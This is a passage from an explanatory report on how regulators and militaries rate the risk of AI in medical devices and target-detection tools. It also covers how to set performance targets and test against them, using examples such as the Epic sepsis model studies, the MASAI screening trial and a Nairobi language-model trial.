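Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples of risk ratings. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department rates high, even though both tools only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat rates lower than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

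A maker cannot improve the rating much by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the FDA sees directing as a matter of degree. An output directs more as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA would also judge a chatbot on how conversations realistically develop. The nurse's chatbot would rate high on the grid because some conversations will reach the question about waiting for the doctor, and a wrong answer could kill the patient.

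When a tool advises people whether to seek care, the FDA also counts both needless referrals and missed ones as errors. Sending everyone to the emergency department would protect the maker from blame, but it would bring patients needless treatment and anxiety, take staff away from others, and lead people to ignore the advice.

Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that a more autonomous function is more likely to cause harm because less oversight lets more wrong outputs through. This holds only if the systems being compared are wrong equally often. If a supervised tool is wrong one time in five and its reviewer catches half the errors, ten wrong outputs per hundred get through. An unsupervised tool that is wrong one time in fifty lets through two. The grid does not measure how often a system is wrong, so a system's position on it can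 show how much testing the system needs but not how dangerous it is.

The grid also leaves out some things a maker would need to know. Covington points out that it doesn't settle whether a function is a device at all, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions relate to classes I to III.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supports the two axes, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that neither makers nor reviewers have a consistent way to place a device on either axis. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The complaint is fair, and much the same one applies to most official definitions of responsible AI.

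The Chamber also wants the FDA to use the grid only to decide how much evidence and risk control a device needs, not as a new set of classes. It fears that sharp lines between regions would lead makers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk".

The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency raises a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume higher risk just because the user is a patient, and would instead consider the whole path from output to treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output.

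The Chamber has a point that information a patient will discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose tonight. But it wants the reviewer's involvement to lower a function's rating on the consequences axis, and supervision already lowers the rating on the activity axis. Unless the FDA is careful, a maker could get credit for the same reviewer twice.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that, in other comments, groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers held responsible for safety and performance. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors. The FDA has left open whether it would need new powers.

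### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act bases most of its risk rating for medical AI on the law on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require outside assessment, so the sepsis alert is high-risk under the AI Act, though its maker might dispute whether it belongs in class IIb or III.

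That status brings duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The assessor checks these along with the device rules. These duties would not apply to a program that only counted last month's sepsis cases for the hospital's managers, because it would not be a medical device.

The duties for medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. They agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list of high-risk systems, which includes triage of emergency patients. A maker who also sold the alert for ranking arrivals in an emergency department could therefore face the duties eight months earlier. A separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, would stop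 the high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices and leave their AI mostly to device law.

Great Britain still applies device regulations from 2002, which put a lot of medical software in class I, where the maker can certify it without an outside assessor. The sepsis alert's class would depend on whether it "allows direct diagnosis" or only supports one. This is hard to tell, because the alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned for some years to move such software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, and the commission took evidence until February 2026.

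The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The drone tool is therefore outside the Act only while the armed forces are its only users. If an army lent it to the border police, the Act would apply. A tool that marks only vehicles might still stay off the high-risk list, but a version that detected people crossing the border would be on it. The maker of a sepsis alert used in a military hospital must still comply with the Act if civilian hospitals can buy the same product.

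### The British defence ratings

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, lists object detection in surveillance images as an example of what it covers, so the drone tool needs a rating. The directive does not cover everyday office software whose output poses little risk.

The project team considers impact and likelihood together and gives each use of AI one of five ratings, which lead to three levels of approval:

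| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other large organisation that runs the project, which can delegate the decision |

A project too cheap to go to ministers on cost alone can therefore still go to them if its ethical risk is high enough. For AI rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

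The rating measures harm, such as the death of a farm labourer. The ministry distinguishes harm from a weapon's intended effects.

The team bases the level of approval on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk if controls are "in place and working as intended". That assumption is reasonable for a tested control but optimistic when the control depends on tired people. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 boxes surround civilian vehicles, and analysts working at a comfortable pace reject 45 of those, so five get through. If the same analysts have to review boxes three times as fast and reject only 25, then 25 get through. A team that assumes the comfortable pace will report a fifth of the actual likelihood, and may send the decision to a lower approver.

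"Major" seems a reasonable guess for the drone tool's risk rating, because the worst outcome is several civilian deaths and at least two people must act before a box leads to a strike. Outsiders cannot confirm the rating because they cannot see the guidance that contains the scales for impact and likelihood.

The ministry's central AI policy unit must be told about AI that is used in applying physical force (which the ministry calls "kinetic effects"), or that is novel or contentious, where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. The wording does not make clear whether this covers every weapon that uses AI or only those with a high rating. The ministry also requires leaders of "medium or high risk" projects to inform their organisation's senior officer for responsible AI, but "medium" and "high" are not among the five ratings. A careful team would report when it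 is unclear whether either requirement applies.

### The American weapon categories

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it can still use software to find, track and rank possible targets or to guide a missile in the final stage of its flight.

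Most autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before use. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense must approve at each stage. The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must still meet testing requirements and allow for human judgment over the use of force.

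The drone tool is in neither category because it is not a weapon, but it could become part of one without any change to its detector. If the army connects it to a missile that homes in on whatever the analyst has confirmed, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the army then removes the analyst's confirmation, the weapon is autonomous, and three of the most senior people in the Pentagon must decide whether to approve it.

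The category is less obvious when an operator selects something broader than a single vehicle. Suppose an operator sets a missile to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in one valley during the next hour. If those vehicles are a "specific target group", the operator has selected them and no senior review is needed. If they aren't, because the operator doesn't know which vehicles are there or whether there are any, the missile selects the targets. Both readings are plausible, but the second seems closer to the rule's purpose, since the missile alone identifies a particular object as an armoured vehicle.

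Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, identifies a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Their basic form is worth keeping because they depend on who selects the target and not on the technology, so they apply as well to a neural network as to a missile from the 1980s. The strongest reason to change them is software like Maven, which can find, rank and propose hundreds of targets a day for an operator to approve. Under the definitions, a weapon that attacks those targets is still semi-autonomous, whether the operator studies each one for ten minutes or approves it in five seconds.

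Whether the Pentagon applies directive 3000.09 may matter more than any update to it. Congress did not write the directive, so Hegseth's new board could presumably waive it, as it could the 2020 principles. However, Congress does require the Pentagon to tell it about changes to the directive.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a legal test rather than a scale of risk. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether a treaty bans it.

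The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of its weapons. Under the protocol, each state decides who conducts the review and does not have to publish it, and most states publish nothing.

It is unclear whether the drone tool needs such a review. The tool is not a weapon, but an army that uses it to find targets may have adopted a new method of warfare. A lawyer who interprets the review requirement broadly would want to know how often the tool confuses civilian and military vehicles, and what analysts do about it. Modest accuracy would not make the tool unlawful, because people still have to verify the target before they attack. An autonomous missile with the same accuracy could be unlawful, because a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a farm truck cannot lawfully be used where both are present.

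Machine learning also makes it harder to tell when a weapon is new. A missile with a larger warhead clearly needs another review, but it is less clear whether a missile needs one after engineers retrain its detector on last month's pictures, even though retraining may change what the missile attacks.

| Version of the drone tool | JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts trucks at the army's own depot | Probably minor | Does not apply | No review |
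| Marks vehicles for an analyst | Perhaps major | Does not apply | Disputed |
| Guides a missile to a vehicle the analyst has confirmed | Special attention; major or higher | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Review |
| Lets a missile search an area and attack any match | Special attention; probably severe or critical | Autonomous, senior review twice | Review, mainly of whether it can distinguish lawful targets |

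### Describing a tool so that it falls below the line

Risk thresholds give developers a reason to stay under them, and sometimes that makes the product worse. In 2022 the FDA decided that decision support tools could avoid regulation only if they offered a list of options. Critics complained that developers had to add artificial choices even when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

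The January 2026 policy on single recommendations removed that incentive but gave makers a milder one, to argue that their product's one output is the only clinically appropriate one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

The Chamber proposes solving this by making requirements rise gradually with risk, so that crossing a threshold adds fewer of them. This would help with how much evidence the FDA expects, but it can't remove the threshold between software that needs authorisation and software that doesn't.

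In defence, the easiest way to lower a risk rating is often to add a person. An analyst who confirms each box reduces the residual risk under the British directive, and an operator who selects each target exempts a weapon from the Pentagon's senior review. On paper, their involvement counts whether or not they have the time and information to say no.

Regulators want some of the changes that lower a rating. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath it. The company accepted a narrower product, which can do less damage. Limiting the drone tool to daylight would be a similar change if software switched it off at dusk, but not if the manual said "for use in daylight" and the tool still ran at night.

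An inspector can often tell the two apart by comparing the stated use with the real one. If a vendor describes a sepsis score as "for information only", the inspector can check whether hospital policy requires nurses to respond to it within the hour, and whether the vendor promises earlier antibiotics in its sales brochure. For the drone tool, the inspector can add boxes drawn around known civilian vehicles to the analysts' queue and count how many the analysts reject. If the team claimed that analysts would reject 90% of such boxes when it asked for a "moderate" rating, and they reject only half, the wrong person approved the tool.

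## Setting performance targets and testing against them

Once a team knows who must approve its system, it has to set a performance target, then test whether the system meets it. The target can be a fixed figure or the level people already achieve without the system.

### Fixed targets and "at least as good as now"

A fixed target is based on what people can tolerate. The hospital that wanted one sepsis alert in five to be right based that figure on its nurses' time. It would want the same figure whether or not it had an older alert to compare with.

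A relative target takes present practice as the standard. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its version "Globally At Least Equivalent". Under its directive, a team may be able to show that the AI does at least as well overall, if the old performance targets are still acceptable. The team may also be able to argue that the AI brings no more risk than the person or technology it replaces. The directive's example is route-planning software for vehicles, which should fail no more often than human planners did.

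This is often a sensible standard. Rejecting a tool because it makes mistakes does no good if the people now doing the job make more. But someone has to measure how well those people do, and an army may never have counted the vehicles its analysts miss. The word "globally" is also a problem, because a good total can hide a bad part. Here is an invented test of the drone tool against analysts working without it:

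| | In the open | Under trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by analysts | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Found by the tool | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The tool meets the target for total vehicles found, but it misses most vehicles under trees. An enemy who noticed this would park there. If all 100 vehicles were under trees, the tool would find 20 and the analysts 70. The team can fix the target by requiring equivalence with the analysts in each condition that matters, though this requires more testing.

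In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The model's advice fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits. It recommended something actively harmful in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. On a simple count the tool did more good than harm, but the patients whose final notes included harmful recommendations may have been safer without it.

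### From sensitivity to the share of alerts that are right

Three fractions describe most of what a yes-or-no alert gets right and wrong:

- Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ all real cases
- Specificity = non-cases left unflagged ÷ all non-cases
- Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose the sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 admissions. The results depend heavily on how many of those patients have sepsis. The last column shows the results for the drone tool if it has the same sensitivity and specificity and is run on 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are military.

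| | Sepsis in 6% | Sepsis in 1% | Military vehicles, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 600 | 100 | 50 |
| Caught | 480 | 80 | 40 |
| Missed | 120 | 20 | 10 |
| False alerts | 940 | 990 | 995 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 34% | 7% | 4% |

The software is equally good in the first two columns. The alerts get worse because there are fewer septic patients to find and slightly more healthy ones to flag by mistake. In general:

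Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For half its boxes to be right, the drone tool could wrongly flag only 40 of the 9,950 civilian vehicles, a specificity of 99.6%. A vendor can hide how often the boxes are wrong by advertising "accuracy", the share of all answers that are correct. A tool that never drew a box would be right about 9,950 of 10,000 vehicles, so its vendor could claim 99.5% accuracy.

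Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alerts. Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

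The AUC does not account for prevalence, so it cannot show what share of alerts will be false. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, the MetroHealth system in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Thresholds also don't transfer well between health systems. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37.

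### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the drone tool's team claims that it mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 school buses for military vehicles. The team shows it n buses and sees no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

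So the team needs to test the tool on about 3,000 buses and find no mistakes. After 300 with no mistakes, it could claim only an error rate below 1 in 100. If the tool gets one of the 3,000 wrong, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000 and the claim fails. The team could still support the claim by testing roughly 4,700 buses in total with no second mistake, but only if it had planned for that beforehand.

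Most targets allow some failures. If a system catches 80% of n cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n). That is 3 percentage points either way for the 600 septic patients in the table and 11 for the 50 military vehicles. A drone tool with a true detection rate of only 70% would still find at least 40 of the 50 vehicles (80%) about 8% of the time.

All these calculations assume independent trials, which real tests rarely provide. The median patient at Michigan had 93 sepsis scores, so 3,000 scores could come from about 32 patients, and a patient's successive scores are usually similar. Wong and colleagues found an AUC there of 0.82 when they counted each patient once, and 0.72 to 0.75 when they counted each score separately, depending on how far ahead the score had to predict. Similarly, 3,000 frames of video for the drone tool might all show the same bus, because at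 25 frames a second they last only two minutes.

Failures also share causes, so a tool that passed 3,000 trials, all flown over one dry valley in clear weather, could still miss everything on its first flight in snow.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a "design effect". A trial of a language model in Kenya assumed a design effect of 1.5, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. With the same design effect, the team would need 4,500 buses instead of 3,000. The design effect for neighbouring video frames could be in the hundreds, so it makes more sense to count separate vehicles on separate days. This adjustment does not make up for conditions that the team never tested.

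Retraining the model partly resets the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested different software. The British directive requires a team that updates an AI to test its old abilities as well as its new ones, since a model can lose old abilities while gaining new ones.

### The Epic sepsis model, before and after 2022

The Epic model shows how far a maker's figures can differ from a customer's. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested version 1 on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. Of the septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients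 an alert is supposed to help.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so treatment that had already begun could affect the score. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but the company had measured something less useful to a hospital.

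These results describe old software, though hospitals have been slow to drop it. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still ran version 1, against 95 on version 2. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems and set each to catch 60% of cases:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

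Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, but it was already sending alerts during the study, which may have made its results look better than they were. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders as part of their criteria for sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not change when version 2 came in, which suggests the effect was small.

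A silent test, in which the model runs but nobody on the wards sees its scores, avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in Massachusetts and neighbouring areas served by the Mass General Brigham system. Set to catch 82% of cases, version 2 was right in 11% of its alerts. They also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis:

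| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same software if they used different definitions, so a target for the alert has to state which definition it uses.

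The two studies differ on how well version 2 predicts sepsis before doctors suspect it. Dutta and colleagues removed every prediction made after a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues removed predictions made after the first order for lactate, cultures or antibiotics, and the AUC at their four sites fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. A hospital considering the alert should run this check on its own records.

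The pattern extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic models, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments, and found that performance was lower and more variable than in the company's own tests. It had few outside tests of the newer versions to include.

None of these sepsis studies can show whether fewer patients die when a hospital switches the alert on. Showing that requires comparing patients treated with the tool to similar patients treated without it.

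### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden made that kind of comparison, with cancers missed at screening as its outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

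The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The researchers set a relative target, allowing the AI group at most 20% more of them than the group screened without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just under the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the target. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

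Choosing 20% was a judgement about patients as much as statistics. It meant accepting up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for other benefits. One benefit was a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of them may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell. The gain appeared in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring.

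MASAI is a good model for other tests because it measured the software and the radiologists together, with the margin fixed in advance. It doesn't show that the AI could read mammograms alone.

### Language models with real patients

Trials of language models in clinics are newer, and fewer measure patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviews 11 studies of various kinds of AI tools, and only five of the studies reported patient outcomes.

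The largest recent trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to work with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years' training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days later. A panel of doctors decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, without knowing which group the patient was in.

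Treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the assistant, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because patients from each clinic were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The assistant did improve the written record, as reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had it.

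The paper's abstract describes the assistance as "safe", which is stronger than its own discussion supports. Unlike MASAI, the trial did not set a limit in advance on how much worse the AI group could do, so finding no difference does not establish equivalence. Twenty-seven patients went into hospital and six died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the assistant. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events that rare. Estimating an upper limit for a single low rate takes far fewer patients than comparing two low rates.

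A clean record in a much smaller study proves little. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's chatbot AMIE took medical histories from real patients at a primary care clinic while a physician watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop any of the 98 conversations on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/n rule, as many as 3% of such conversations could still need stopping, or up to three a day at a clinic that used the chatbot with 100 patients daily.

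That bound applies only to patients like those in the study, which excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was a mental health problem, and anyone who needed emergency care. The chatbot never had to send a real patient to the emergency department, which is the hardest decision such a tool must get right. The study also had no comparison group.

Testing with written cases is cheaper than testing in clinics and allows tighter control. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two randomised trials in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In the diagnosis trial, 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the treatment trial, 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 and took about two minutes longer per case. These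 results can justify a trial in a clinic, which is still needed because written cases leave out the examination and the patient's own account.

The results of all these trials also go out of date quickly. The Nairobi trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and much stronger models were available when the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and they are probably right. But a hospital that buys a newer model has no trial of that model, and has to decide how much of the old evidence applies to it.

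### Testing against terrain, camouflage and deception

Nothing comparable to MASAI appears to be public for military vehicle detectors. The published experiments mostly test detectors in a new location, such as the tests of off-the-shelf detectors on images from France and Norway. Results on camouflage and decoys are much harder to find, so most of what outsiders can learn is about the rules for testing.

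The British directive has the most detailed public rules. If the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, the team must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was made for and those it will meet in service, and test how far performance drops. For any AI, the team must test across the whole operational design domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases. Its security analysis must consider enemies who feed the system misleading inputs or corrupt its training data. The directive sets no number of trials or pass mark for any of this.

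Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of light and three degrees of concealment give 36 combinations in which the drone tool has to pass. If it were tested on 60 vehicles in each combination and missed none, the team could claim a miss rate below 5% in every one. That would take 2,160 separate sightings of vehicles that someone had driven into place and, in many cases, hidden. Few detectors would find every vehicle under a camouflage net, so the team would need even more sightings to support the same claim.

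Decoys can lower the share of the tool's boxes that are right without changing its sensitivity to real military vehicles or its specificity on civilian traffic. Suppose engineers have raised specificity to 99.6%, so that half the boxes are right, with 40 on real military vehicles and 40 on civilian ones. The enemy then puts out 200 inflatable tanks, and the tool marks 80% of them. Only 17% of its 240 boxes now contain a real target. A test that used only genuine vehicles would have missed this drop.

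The 3/n bound is also unreliable against an intelligent opponent, because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and an enemy looks for cases that don't. One partial remedy is to give a separate team the tool and a few weeks to defeat it, and then report what the team needed to do so. A commander can then judge whether defeating the tool takes a laboratory or only simple materials such as a tarpaulin, although the exercise doesn't produce a failure rate.

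Real battlefield data is scarce because wars are rare, armies classify the images, and equipment and tactics change from one war to the next. The ground truth, meaning what was really there, is scarcer still. Nobody can go behind enemy lines to check whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a grain truck, and a strike may destroy the evidence. Tanks that everyone missed never enter the records, so sensitivity measured on combat footage is probably too high. Hospitals have a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues could count patients as septic only if doctors eventually took cultures and gave antibiotics, but an untreated patient usually gets visibly worse within days, and somebody notices.

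Exercises supply ground truth because an army knows where its own tanks are. But those tanks differ from the enemy's, and their crews may hide less carefully than people whose lives depend on it. Computer-generated images can fill gaps in the data. The directive warns that such images need checking for features that a model can pick up on but a person wouldn't notice, such as an unnaturally clean edge around each simulated vehicle.

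The directive also suggests giving rare kinds of object more than their natural share of the data, so that the model learns to recognise them. This is sensible for training but can make test results misleading. Suppose a tool detects military vehicles with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the vehicles in the test set are military, 89% of those it marks as military will be correct. On a road where one vehicle in 200 is military, only 4% will be.

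In the United States, the makers and the Pentagon first test a system during development. Before full production, government testers carry out operational testing to check whether it works in realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which covers weapons in general, not AI in particular, found that the Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly left out practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' views throughout. GAO wanted those practices because they would make testing faster and better, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven of its 13 recommendations.

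The Pentagon has been reducing its oversight of testing. In May 2025 Hegseth told the office that oversees operational testing to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. A memorandum in November ordered less test oversight across the department. Less paperwork may speed up useful testing, but an independent office is the most likely to insist on tests the project team would rather skip, such as a flight over snow.

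### Results by subgroup

Easy cases can dominate an overall figure. The AUC of 0.89 in the silent test by Dutta and colleagues covered everyone who came to the hospitals, and 68% of those visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and it is easy to score a patient with a sprained ankle below one with a failing kidney. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The example alert is for inpatients, so 0.75 is closer to what its hospital should expect.

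Both version 2 studies also compared the model's performance by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Wong and colleagues found no group for which it did clearly better or worse after adjusting for how common sepsis was in each group. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. These results are encouraging, but an AUC by group doesn't show how many cases the alert misses in each group at the hospital's chosen threshold. And if doctors overlook sepsis more often in some groups, the audit can't detect those missed cases because they aren't counted as sepsis.

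Sample size is again a problem for small groups. The silent test had 36 cases of sepsis among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. If an alert caught 80% of 36 cases, the margin of error would be 13 points either way, too wide to rule out a serious shortfall. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms, because with 20 groups and the usual 5% test, at least one will probably look bad by chance. A team can limit both problems by naming the groups before the test, collecting extra cases for the ones it worries about most, and repeating the test for any group that does badly.

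For the drone tool, the relevant groups are vehicle types, regions and seasons, and civilian vehicles need as much attention as military ones. A tool could have excellent specificity overall and still misidentify most water tankers as army fuel trucks, in which case nearly all the harm from that error would fall on the tanker drivers.

### Reporting guidelines

A reader can check these things only if the researchers report them. Medical researchers have agreed on lists of what a paper must contain, and several now have versions for AI. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers models that predict or diagnose, and both studies of Epic's version 2 followed it. CONSORT-AI, which the Nairobi trial followed, covers randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for such trials, and DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in clinics.

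Researchers following the lists report, among other things, whom they included and excluded, how they defined the outcome, which version of the software they used and how people used its output. Readers of the Nairobi trial can therefore see that it tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and excluded patients who needed emergency treatment.

None of the reporting checklists sets a minimum score for model performance. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI fully even if its model is useless, though readers will be able to tell that from the paper. A good report is still worth requesting from a vendor because it becomes evidence in the assurance case, where someone has to argue that a result from four other health systems applies to the buyer's own.

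The British directive calls for some of the same things in defence, including measures of how much of the operational design domain the tests covered. The drone tool's team could publish a table showing how many vehicles the tests included for each combination of terrain, light and concealment, and keep the scores secret. But the ministry would probably classify the table too, because the empty cells would show an enemy the conditions in which nobody had tested the tool.

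## Assembling the evidence: technical standards and the assurance case

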